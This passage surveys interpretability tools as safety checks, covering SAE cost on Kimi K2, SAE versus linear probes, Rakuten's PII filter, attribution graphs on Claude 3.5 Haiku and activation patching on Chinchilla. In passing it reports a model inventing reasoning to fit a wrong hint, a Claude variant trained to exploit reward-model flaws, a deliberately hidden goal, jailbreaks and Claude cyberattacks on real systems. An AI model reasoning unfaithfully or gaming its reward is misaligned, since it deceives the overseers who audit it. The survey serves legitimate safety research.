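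A complete dictionary may not exist. As a dictionary grows, one broad feature often splits into several narrow ones, so some of the new features repeat what the smaller dictionary already had. Google DeepMind's interpretability team writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that near-complete reverse-engineering of a model still feels far out of reach.

### Running the dictionary on live traffic

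A runtime check that only reads features needs the encoder but not the decoder. On Kimi K2, each feature takes 14,336 operations per token, so the cost depends directly on the size of the dictionary. The calculations below are for an SAE on one layer of Kimi K2 or its larger successor, Kimi K3:

| Features | Operations per token | Compared with Kimi K2's forward pass | Compared with Kimi K3's |
|---|---|---|---|
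| 65,536 | 0.94 billion | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 1,048,576 | 15 billion | 23% | 7% |
| 34 million | 487 billion | 7.6 times | 2.3 times |
| 1 billion | 14 trillion | 224 times | 69 times |

By this measure, a dictionary with 65,536 features uses little enough compute to be practical, about as much as Anthropic's whole cascade against weapons questions. Putting one on each of Kimi K2's 61 layers would add about 90% to the model's compute. A million features on a single layer would take too much compute for a check on all traffic, and the encoder would occupy about 15 gigabytes of GPU memory at two bytes per number. Lieberum and colleagues found that this lower precision had a negligible effect on their SAEs.

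Engineers can avoid most of this computation if the autoencoder uses the JumpReLU rule, because whether a feature is active then depends only on its own raw score and threshold. Once they know which features matter, they can keep those rows of the encoder and discard the rest. Monitoring 100 chosen features then takes the same arithmetic as running 100 linear probes, about 0.002% of Kimi K2's forward pass. This doesn't work with TopK, where the encoder has to score every feature to find the highest ones.

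People need the full dictionary only while they are still searching for features, and they don't have to search all traffic. Running a million-feature dictionary on 1% of exchanges would add about 0.23% to the total computation. Before a release, a developer could run 100 million tokens of test conversations through the model in about 16 GPU-hours at Goodfire's speed, plus the time needed to run the encoder.

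Interpreting the output is harder than computing it. If 100 features are active at each token, a session of 200,000 tokens produces 20 million feature readings, whereas a probe produces one score. Software can rank the readings by how unusual they are, but unusual features aren't necessarily dangerous. A language model or a person still has to review the top-ranked readings and decide what they mean.

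### Ordinary probes usually win

The obvious alternative to an SAE for detecting a known property is a probe on the original activations. An SAE probe uses the feature strengths as input instead. Researchers had good reason to expect SAE probes to do better, because if the features match real concepts, a classifier that uses a few of them should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in a small or messy training set.

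Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 datasets, with subjects ranging from grammar to whether a headline appeared on a front page. For each dataset, they trained a classifier on the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between positive and negative examples. They then imagined an engineer who tries several kinds of probe and picks the one that does best on validation data, and tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the final results.

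With plenty of clean data, the engineer would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average result would have been slightly worse. SAEs also gave no gain on average when the training data was cut to as few as two examples, one class was made rare, or some examples were given the wrong label, although these conditions should have favoured them. On eight datasets where the test examples differed from the training examples, ordinary logistic regression generally did better than SAE probes.

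An SAE probe can fail when the text is in another language. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the test sentences, because the feature responded to the English words rather than their meaning.

Earlier work at Anthropic found a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, but Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that the comparison was too easy for the SAE probes. In their own tests, SAE probes that read only the last token beat the alternatives on 2.2% of datasets. Letting SAE probes read every token raised this share to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also read every token, using the kind of attention probe that Google later tested on Gemini.

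Smith and colleagues tested a task closer to a real safety check, detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. Their test set drew on different sources from the training set and included jailbreaks the probes had never seen, along with harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question. An ordinary linear probe scored an AUROC of about 0.999 on this test set. A classifier using about 20 SAE features could fit the training data but did noticeably worse on the test set. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap.

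The SAE discarded some of the relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations, AUROC fell by only about 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. With the SAE fine-tuned on chats, it still fell by 0.039 on unfamiliar data.

These results come from models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. SAEs have improved since, but when Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published over about 14 months, they found only a slight upward trend that could easily be noise. *Gemma Scope* had listed detecting jailbreaks as an open problem that SAEs might help with.

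Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that these tests don't show whether SAEs break activations down well. Even a perfect SAE might not produce classifiers that generalise much better than ordinary ones. Smith and colleagues partly agree, and write that they became less sure that an ideal SAE should do better. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few basic concepts. The objection matters for what SAEs reveal about a model, but it doesn't help anyone choose a runtime check, because an SAE would still cost a developer more and catch fewer harmful requests.

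Google DeepMind's team drew a similar conclusion about its own research and said in March 2025 that it was giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeated this and introduced the largest set of SAEs so far. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes".

### Looking for something nobody listed

The team kept using SAEs for exploration. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls them powerful for discovering unexpected things inside a model, but advises researchers who know what they are looking for to build a dataset and study it directly. Its listed successes include finding how a model represents whether it knows facts about a person, and recovering a goal that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model. Some developers also use SAEs in release audits for this kind of discovery.

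Smith and colleagues found a more mundane example in their own data, which combined harmful requests from one collection with harmless requests from another. One of the SAE features that best separated the two responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before training any probes, so some of the ordinary probes' excellent results came from data that an SAE had helped to clean.

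Ordinary probes may also find the dataset flaws that SAEs reveal. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, Kantamneni and colleagues found that one of the most useful SAE features responded mainly to full stops. The AI texts usually ended with one, while the human texts more often ended with a space. They then trained an ordinary probe and ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text, where it also reacted most strongly to punctuation. In another dataset, both methods exposed sentences with the wrong grammar labels.

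This weakens the case for SAEs but doesn't remove it. An SAE doesn't need the labelled examples that an ordinary probe requires, and it splits a pattern into several features that an engineer can check separately. If the aim is to examine a dataset, the SAE doesn't have to be built for the deployed model. Smith and colleagues suggest using an existing one for a model like Gemma 2, which costs a developer almost nothing because Google has already paid to build it.

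A dictionary trained on another model isn't enough to study a new model's own behaviour, because if the new model has learned to do something nobody thought to test for, the evidence would be in its own activations. A few thousand dollars of computation for one layer is a small part of the cost of a release, even if most searches find nothing. Paying people to follow up the odd features costs more, and nobody can say how many hours they would need to find something important.

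### Rakuten's filter for personal data

Rakuten, a large Japanese technology company, has put an SAE into regular service to filter names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses out of messages to its AI agents before other systems process them. The company couldn't train on real customers' data, so the filter had to learn from synthetic examples and then work on real messages in English and Japanese.

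Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes how Rakuten runs a separate, smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each message and reads its activations instead of those of the model that answers users. An SAE with 32,768 features decomposes the activations from a middle layer, and a classifier then predicts whether each token belongs to one of the four kinds of personal data. Goodfire calls this the first known use of SAEs by a company as a guardrail for language models.

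The SAE probe generalized better than the ordinary probes from synthetic to real messages, which surprised the researchers. They suggest several reasons. The difference between training and real data was unusually large, the task was to classify single tokens instead of whole prompts, and much of the text was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support. The SAE was also smaller relative to the model than most in earlier studies, so its features may have split less. On English text alone, the SAE probe had no advantage.

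The system costs one-tenth as much as GPT-5 Mini and one-five-hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.1 when those models are used as monitors with similar accuracy. A Goodfire customer page gives the range as 15 to 500 times cheaper. The probe reached an F1 score of 96%, compared with 51% for Llama 3.1 8B when it was prompted to do the same task.

Very little of the saving comes from the SAE, because ordinary probes on the same small model would cost the same, as Goodfire points out. A fine-tuned DeBERTa, an older and considerably smaller language model, matched the SAE probe at finding the exact boundaries of each item and beat it when partial matches counted. Goodfire argues for the SAE because a company can add many more probes to the same small model at almost no extra cost, while a fine-tuned classifier needs more training for each new task. The figures come from the company that sold the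 system. Notes for a 2026 interview with Goodfire by Latent Space, a technology podcast, list personal data among the tasks where SAE features sometimes do worse than ordinary activations.

Rakuten's design also takes much more compute to run than a probe inside the main model. Llama 3.1 8B performs about 16 billion operations per token, a quarter of Kimi K2's forward pass, and the SAE's encoder adds less than 0.3 billion. Stopping Llama after the layer the SAE reads would bring the total below 10% of Kimi K2's forward pass. But a separate model works with any main model, including a closed one whose activations the customer can't read.

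## Attribution graphs on Claude 3.5 Haiku: transcoders and the cost of tracing one answer

An SAE shows which features are active while a model writes a word, but not how those features led to the word. An attribution graph is meant to show this. The best-known graphs come from two papers that Anthropic published in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small production model. Each graph explains one token of an answer to a short prompt. A trained researcher may need an hour or two to read it, and only about a quarter of prompts yield a satisfying account. That rules out graphs as a runtime check, but a developer could use them to investigate a few worrying answers before a release.

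### Copying a computation instead of an activation

Attribution graphs use transcoders instead of SAEs because a layer's feed-forward step is nonlinear, so the effect of one input depends on the others. With an SAE on each side of the step, a researcher would know which features went in and which came out, but not which input features caused which output features. A transcoder approximates the step using a few active features. Each feature reads from one direction and writes to another, so the researcher can calculate how much one feature contributes to the next.

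An ordinary transcoder covers one layer. Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read at one layer and write to that layer and every later one. The feature strengths at layer ℓ are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

where x(ℓ) is the activation and E(ℓ) holds the learned reading directions. JumpReLU sets weak scores to zero, as in an SAE. The predicted feed-forward output at layer ℓ adds up contributions from that layer and all the earlier ones:

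ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Each D holds the directions that one layer's features write at layer ℓ. Training minimises

loss = Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh(c × ‖Dᵢ‖ × aᵢ)

The first sum compares the prediction with the real output y(ℓ) at each layer. The second sum runs over all the features, and ‖Dᵢ‖ is the combined size of everything feature i writes. The tanh function is 0 for an inactive feature and levels off at 1 for a strong one, so the second term roughly counts the active features.

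Cross-layer transcoders make the graphs shorter because their features can write to many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged the chain into features at the first layer. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but merging can hide real interactions. In this case, the graph leaves out how Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other, which the ordinary transcoders showed.

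### What the dictionary costs

Anthropic's largest dictionary for Haiku has 30 million features across all layers, and the company trained it on about 16 billion tokens. Anthropic doesn't publish Haiku's dimensions, so there is no way to work out what this cost. Ameisen and colleagues do give estimates for two of Google's open Gemma 2 models, in hours on an H100 (a widely used Nvidia GPU) at half its peak speed. The last column uses the same assumed rent of $3 per hour as the SAE estimates, and the Kimi K2 row is an extrapolation:

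| Model | Features | Training tokens | Operations | H100-hours | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 210 | $630 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 3,844 | $11,500 |
| Kimi K2 | 30 million | 16 billion | 6.5 × 10²³ | 360,000 | $1.1 million |

The extrapolation works as follows. Each feature has one reading direction and, on average, writing directions for about half the layers:

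weights ≈ features × width × (1 + layers/2)

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and a width of 2,304, so the 6N rule gives 3.9 × 10²⁰ operations, very close to the published estimate. For Kimi K2, a dictionary as large as Haiku's would have 6.8 trillion weights, almost seven times as many as the model.

Training the transcoders requires the inputs and outputs of every layer's feed-forward step, which would take up about 28 petabytes for 16 billion tokens of Kimi K2. Storing them for a month, at $20 per terabyte, would add $560,000 to the cost.

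Few features are active at any token, so software that skipped the inactive ones could in principle cut the number of operations by a factor of up to half the number of layers, or about 30 for Kimi K2. Anthropic hadn't built this when it published the method. Ordinary transcoders have far fewer weights per feature but need more features to do the same job. Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders did at least as well for the same training compute.

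Either way, the cost is much higher than the few thousand dollars of computation that went into Goodfire's SAE, mainly because tracing an answer requires covering every layer. A developer pays this cost once per model and can then trace any number of prompts.

### How a graph traces "Austin"

Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". A person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas, then recall the capital of Texas. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

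The researchers start by replacing the feed-forward steps with the transcoder's features, which produces an imperfect copy called the replacement model. Anthropic tested this on an 18-layer research model with a dictionary of 10 million features, and the copy's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time. The test was fairly hard because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The 50% figure doesn't apply to Haiku, where the copy is probably worse. Haiku's largest dictionary had an average reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model's, even though it used more active features per token (235 versus 88).

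To make the copy's output exactly match the original model's on this prompt, the researchers add an error term at each layer and token, equal to the difference between the real feed-forward output and the transcoder's prediction. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, and the scaling factors that keep activations at a steady size, using the values from the original run. In the adjusted copy, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear.

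An arrow in the graph from feature s to feature t has the strength

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active the first feature is and w(s→t) is how much each unit of it adds to the second feature's raw score. To get w, the researchers take everything that s writes at the layers before t, follow it through the frozen attention, and measure how well it lines up with the direction that t reads. For example, if a Texas feature has a strength of 2 and w is 0.3, it adds 0.6 to the raw score of a feature that promotes the word "Austin". All the arrows into a feature, including those from error terms and input tokens, add up to its raw score.

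Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, which is too many to read. The researchers rank features by their total influence on the output, including indirect paths, and drop the weak ones. The default settings remove about nine tenths of the features and 499 of every 500 arrows, and the pruned graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. In one example, the default settings left 55 points in the graph, while a setting that kept more of the influence left 236.

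The remaining features include many near-duplicates, so a researcher groups those that play the same role on this prompt. Several features related to Texas become one group, called a supernode. In another example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter matters for completing an acronym. Anthropic tried to automate the grouping but found no method that handled every case.

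The finished graph for the Dallas prompt contains two paths to "Austin". Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". A weaker path runs directly from Dallas to Austin.

Finally, the researchers tested the graph on the original model with a form of patching. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

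### How much the test confirms

The Sacramento result is strong evidence because it concerns the model's actual answer. Some of the other results are less informative because, with attention frozen, an arrow between two features describes fixed arithmetic, so suppressing the first feature almost has to weaken the second. The real test is whether the later steps change accordingly, as they did in the Sacramento result.

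The researchers often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal strength to change an answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the features capture only part of the mechanism, so the rest of the model keeps supporting the original answer.

In a broader test on 20 prompts, the researchers removed each feature in turn and compared the effects on other features with the graph's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, so a strong path in a graph usually reflects a real effect in the model. But when they disturbed the original model and its adjusted copy in the same way, the two responded similarly one layer later and then diverged. A graph is therefore less reliable for a long chain of steps than for a short one.

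### Hours of reading, cents of computation

Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained researcher can spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture after one or two hours. Testing can take longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts the total at a few hours, even for prompts of tens of words.

If each graph takes 1.5 hours to read and a quarter of them are satisfying, each satisfying account takes about six hours, including the time spent on failures. That comes to $300 at the $50 an hour assumed for reviewers of Kimi K3 sessions, and people who can read these graphs probably cost more.

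Neither paper gives the machine time for a graph, so this is a rough estimate. A graph takes one backward pass per active feature. At Haiku's 235 active features per token, a 100-token prompt has 23,500. A backward pass that computes gradients only for activations takes about as much computation as a forward pass, so on Kimi K2 the whole graph would take up to 1.5 × 10¹⁷ operations. At the speed in Anthropic's estimates, that is five minutes on one H100, or about 25 cents. The true number of operations is probably lower, because these passes skip the feed-forward steps and cover only the layers before each feature. However, the chips may run less efficiently than they do in training, which would raise the time and price.

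For short prompts, the computing cost of an attribution graph is negligible compared with the cost of the researcher's time. The method would still be impractical as a runtime check, because it takes up to 23,500 times as much computation as processing the prompt and explains only one token.

### Why long agent sessions are out of reach

A prompt twice as long has twice as many active features, and each backward pass has to cover twice as many tokens. The cost of a full graph therefore grows with the square of the length:

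| Prompt length | Backward passes | H100 time | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 23,500 | 5 minutes | $0.25 |
| 1,000 tokens | 235,000 | 8 hours | $25 |
| 10,000 tokens | 2.35 million | 840 hours | $2,500 |
| 200,000 tokens | 47 million | 330,000 hours | $1 million |

The last row uses the length of the example agent session for Kimi K3 and leaves out the extra compute attention needs as the session gets longer. Anthropic's researchers sometimes avoid computing the full graph. They start at the output, find the features with the most influence on it, and trace back only from those. If 1,000 features were enough, a graph for the 200,000-token session would take about seven hours on an H100 and cost $21. But so few features might not explain a decision in such a long session.

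The researchers hadn't applied the method to prompts longer than about a hundred tokens. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* attributes this partly to engineering and partly to the graphs, which get more complicated as the reasoning gets longer. Each step of the tracing also loses some information, and the losses add up.

Choosing what to trace is also hard. A graph explains one output token, but an agent's decision to delete a file may develop over several paragraphs of reasoning and a dozen commands. The token that names the file may only repeat a decision made much earlier. An investigator would have to guess which token mattered, or trace many and find a way to combine the results.

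### What the frozen parts hide

Freezing attention makes the arithmetic simple, but the graph then shows what information moved between tokens and not why. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model completes it with "Sally" by looking for what followed "Aunt" the first time. Haiku's graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but doesn't show how the model found it.

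The same thing happens with multiple-choice questions. When Haiku correctly answered "B" to a question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that it had taken the B from the correct option, but not how it had identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases. The limitation may especially affect agents, because much of their work is finding the relevant line in earlier text.

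A later post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread extends the graphs to show which features caused one token to attend to another. It reports analyses that weren't possible before, but lists many open questions about attention.

Error terms leave a different kind of gap. They can feed into features, but nothing feeds into them, so a path traced backward stops when it reaches one. On an example prompt for the research model, 39% of the influence on the output came from error terms, compared with 63% for ordinary transcoders of the same total size. The share is higher on unusual inputs. When one user disguised a request for password-stealing malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, Haiku refused, but almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. This is a problem for a safety tool because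 jailbreaks often use deliberately unusual text.

Graphs also leave out inactive features by default. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active unless something suppresses them, such as recognising a famous name. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher needs to know why those features were inactive. The team found this mechanism by comparing prompts about the basketball player Michael Jordan and an invented Michael Batkin, but someone has to think of a suitable comparison first.

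For these reasons, finding nothing suspicious in a set of graphs is weak evidence that a model is safe. Lindsey and colleagues say this result should lower one's estimate of the danger only very slightly, because the method could easily have missed a problem.

A positive finding can be much more useful. When Haiku got a hard maths problem along with a wrong hint, its written steps looked like a calculation, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to invent an intermediate result that fitted. An LLM monitor that read only the text could easily have missed this. Another study examined a variant of Claude trained to exploit flaws in the models that score answers during training. It had a habit of adding a verse about the poem it had just written. The graph traced this habit to features representing those flaws, and suppressing them cut the share of answers with the extra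 verse from about 48% to 12%. But the researchers had identified the features before drawing the graph, so the graph only explained a problem they already knew about.

### Open tools and the sizes they reach

In March 2025, anyone outside Anthropic who wanted a graph would have had to build most of this themselves. Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced circuit-tracer, a free library that participants in its fellowship programme developed with the research group Decode Research. It computes graphs for open models, displays them and runs the interventions that test them. Users can also explore graphs in a browser on Neuronpedia, a public site for interpretability data, which has published replications and extensions by researchers at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

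The library needs transcoders that are already trained. For Gemma 3 models, researchers can use the ones in Gemma Scope 2 and skip training, the step that takes the most compute. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), the paper on the library, reports tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters. *CLT-Forge* (2026) adds an open library for training cross-layer transcoders for models that don't have any.

None of this removes the need for people to read the graphs. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to Gemma 3 4B working on images and text, using ordinary transcoders trained for the purpose. Human experts still derive the final circuit from each graph.

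It is also possible to do without a transcoder. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, trace the model's own neurons, the individual units inside its feed-forward steps. They score each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the output:

score = m × ∂(output)/∂m

where m is the neuron's activation and the output is the summed score of the five most likely next tokens. One backward pass gives the scores for every neuron at once. The system keeps those above a threshold and then computes the arrows between them. It needs further gradients to work out each neuron's role, but no dictionary, which for a model like Kimi K2 could save a million dollars.

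Researchers disagree about how much is lost by using neurons instead of learned features. Ameisen and colleagues found neurons clearly worse than transcoder features on every measure they used, including how easy they are to interpret. Arora and colleagues cite their earlier finding that circuits made of neurons are about as compact as circuits made of SAE features. They ran most of their experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and repeated some on Qwen3 32B, the largest open model in this group. Qwen3 32B has about one thirtieth of Kimi K2's total parameters, but about as many as K2 uses for each token.

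### Letting a language model read the graph

*ADAG* also automates reading the graph. It groups neurons that respond to the same input tokens and push the output in the same direction, then uses language models to describe each group and score the descriptions. On the Dallas-type questions, the automatic descriptions predicted which input tokens activated a group about as well as human labels did, with average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78. They were better at predicting the groups' effects on the output, at 0.81 against 0.65. The comparison favours the automatic descriptions because the system generated several for each group and kept the one that scored best on the same measure. People still choose the number of groups.

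The system found groups of neurons responsible for a jailbreak that gets Llama 3.1 8B to give harmful medical advice, and the researchers could steer the behaviour by changing those neurons. This is closer to what a release audit needs than another result about how a model answers questions on state capitals.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tried a simpler method, giving GPT-5 mini a short description of each feature in a graph and asking it to form the groups. This cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one with about 585. A researcher would need one or two hours to do the same work.

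They tested the groups on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half about US states and half about countries. In 97 cases, the model formed a group for the unstated middle step, such as Texas. In two of the others it missed the relevant features, and in the third the pruned graph didn't contain any. Suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely and strengthening them made it more likely, so the groups affected the answer and weren't just plausible labels.

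On 15 human-annotated graphs, the automatic groups were at least as easy to identify from their descriptions as the human ones. Scores like these are weak evidence, for the same reasons as with SAE features. The method also doesn't use the graph's arrows or each feature's layer and position. Its labels for arithmetic were too coarse to show how the model adds.

An earlier approach groups features by how they respond to related prompts. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* reports that on two capital-city circuits, about 53% of the influence in the resulting graphs ran through features rather than error terms. A person still has to approve the list of concepts.

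Cheap automated annotation lets researchers search for problems nobody suspected. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting they were, and read the top ten themselves. The annotation would cost about $50 at 5 cents per graph. People would have needed 1,000 to 2,000 hours at one to two hours per graph, which would cost $50,000 to $100,000 at the same assumed wage.

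Two of the ten were interesting. In one, the model was completing a sentence about a highway that begins to follow "the North". Features for rivers were active although the text never mentioned water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". It had apparently settled on a river before naming one. Two harmless examples from 1,000 graphs aren't enough for a developer to estimate how often the search would catch something dangerous. All of this work used Gemma 2 2B, a model far smaller than any frontier system, on snippets of one or two sentences.

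Anthropic has moved towards other tools. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that over the past year the company's interpretability team had turned from fully decomposing models towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Finding the causes of unwanted behaviour is still one of the team's priorities, and it has recently investigated cyberattacks that Claude carried out against real systems. Such an attack probably takes an agent many steps, and attribution graphs work worst on tasks with many steps.

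## Activation patching on Chinchilla 70B: one run per component

Activation patching directly tests whether part of a model causes a behaviour by swapping an activation from one run into another. It needs no dictionary or training. Each part requires its own run, so testing every part of a large model can take billions of runs, although newer methods estimate the same effects with about as much computation as four runs. Patching still doesn't work as a runtime check, because someone has to design each experiment around a particular question. It is more useful before a release, to confirm what a tool that needs less computation has found.

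### Swapping the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower

*PatchLens* (2026) explains the method with two prompts that differ only in the landmark. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher first runs the Eiffel Tower prompt (the clean run) and saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt (the corrupted run). In a third run, the researcher repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one from the clean run. The later layers then use the altered activation. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried enough information about the landmark to change the answer.

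Researchers often measure the shift in logits, the model's raw scores for each possible next token. Let D be the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". If D is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the swap has recovered three quarters of the difference:

(2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 75%

A score of 50% would be harder to interpret. D would be 0, and Nanda warns in *Attribution Patching* that a patch can produce this result just by damaging the model until it favors neither answer.

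Copying clean activations into the corrupted run shows which components are sufficient to produce the answer, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run shows which are necessary. If two attention heads hold the same information, either may be sufficient and neither necessary. Some models also have backup heads that take over when another head fails, so patching an important head can have no effect.

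### What a probe can't show

A probe might learn to tell French landmarks from Italian ones perfectly, using information the model never used to choose a city. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), probing finds correlations between internal states and outputs, while patching supports causal claims. In patching, the researcher swaps one activation and keeps everything else about the run the same, so any change in the answer must come from the swap. In *Represented but misread*, for example, probes transferred between two versions of a model, and patching was needed to find which activations carried the change in behaviour.

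The causal claim applies only to the contrast the researcher chose. Both landmark prompts ask for a city, so swapping activations between them can't show how the model determines that the answer should be a city. The result also depends on the prompts, the size of the part being swapped and the measure of behaviour, according to *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026). *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) found little consensus on which methods to use.

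Correlation is enough for most misuse checks. A probe that detects weapons requests is useful whether or not the model relies on the signal the probe reads. Causal evidence matters more when a developer wants to know why a model misbehaved.

### How Chinchilla picks a letter

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested whether methods developed on small models would work on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model DeepMind released in 2022. The researchers used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time, while a 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about the same as guessing. The researchers studied only how Chinchilla turned its knowledge of the right answer into an A, B, C or D, not how it knew the answer.

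The researchers first calculated how much each head and each feed-forward step added directly to the correct letter's logit, which takes only one forward pass per question. Averaged over 128 questions, 32 heads and 13 feed-forward steps accounted for 80% of the positive direct effects. The researchers then patched only these 45 components, one at a time, using activations from a question with a different correct letter. When they patched all 45 together, the model mostly gave the letter that was correct for the other question.

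Some of the 45 were "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the right option's letter and raise its score. Another head, in layer 24, had a small direct effect but a large effect when patched, because it passes information about which option is right to the correct letter heads. Haiku's attribution graphs leave out this kind of selection because they hold attention patterns fixed.

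The explanation did not generalize well to other answer labels. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the correct-letter heads tracked something like "the Nth item in a list". They compressed the signals these heads use to find the right letter to three dimensions without hurting performance on ordinary questions. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and these heads seemed to contribute nothing.

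Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation for two of their patching results. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller effects when patched, and on questions where B was correct, almost all 45 components seemed to work against the right answer. They describe this kind of research as labour intensive, and the work of seven authors produced a partial account of one step in answering one type of question.

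### The cost of testing everything

Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, so patching every head takes 5,120 forward passes per pair of prompts, plus the clean and corrupted runs. Patching each head separately at every token position multiplies that number by the length of the prompt. The smallest components are the neurons in the feed-forward layers. *AtP\** (Kramár et al., 2024) counts 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position in Chinchilla for a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

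By the 2N rule, each run on a 100-token prompt takes about 1.4 × 10¹³ operations. These estimates use the same H100 speed and $3 hourly rent as the ones for transcoders:

| Parts tested | Prompt length | Runs | H100 time | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 45 chosen components | 100 tokens | 45 | 1 second | under 1 cent |
| Every head | 100 tokens | 5,120 | 2.4 minutes | $0.12 |
| Every head at every position | 100 tokens | 512,000 | 4 hours | $12 |
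| Every neuron at every position | 1,024 tokens | 2.7 billion | 210,000 hours | $640,000 |

The times hold only if the chips process many patched runs together. Software that reuses the layers before each patch could roughly halve the times. But researchers need many pairs of prompts, because one pair may be unusual. With 128 pairs, testing every head costs about $15, testing every head at every position costs about $1,500, and testing every neuron costs $82 million.

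A developer can easily afford to patch every head on short prompts, but long agent sessions cost far more. Kimi K2 has 3,904 heads, so patching each one at every position of a 200,000-token session would take 781 million runs through the whole session. That would cost about $17 million, not counting the extra attention computation that long inputs need.

### Estimating every effect at once

Attribution patching replaces all these runs with two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda developed it while working at Anthropic. It estimates the effect of each swap as

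estimated effect = (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂D/∂a

where a is the activation, or the output of a single head or neuron, and ∂D/∂a is its gradient in the corrupted run. If the swap would raise one number from 1 to 3 and the gradient for that number is 0.5, it adds 1 to the estimate. The two forward passes supply the values of a, and the backward pass supplies all the gradients together.

If the backward pass counts as two forward passes, the total compute equals about four forward passes, however many components the researcher tests. Nanda calculates a 30,000-fold saving in compute for the heads of GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. The saving for Chinchilla's heads would be about 128,000-fold.

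The estimate assumes that D changes linearly with the activation. In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 Small, the estimate worked well for the outputs of individual heads but badly for a layer's whole activation, where the swap is a much bigger change. Researchers can often patch whole activations exactly instead, because a model has far fewer of them than heads or neurons.

Kramár and colleagues identify two situations in which attribution patching misses important components. One is saturated attention. A head's attention to a token follows an S-shaped curve, which is almost flat near 0% and 100%. Suppose a head gives 99.8% of its attention to one token, and the swap would cut this to 12%. The gradient at the starting point is so small that attribution patching could predict a drop of only 2 percentage points.

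The other is cancellation. A head might raise D by 10 directly and lower it by 9 through a later layer, for a true effect of 1. If the method overestimates the second effect by 11%, the estimated total is about zero and the head looks irrelevant.

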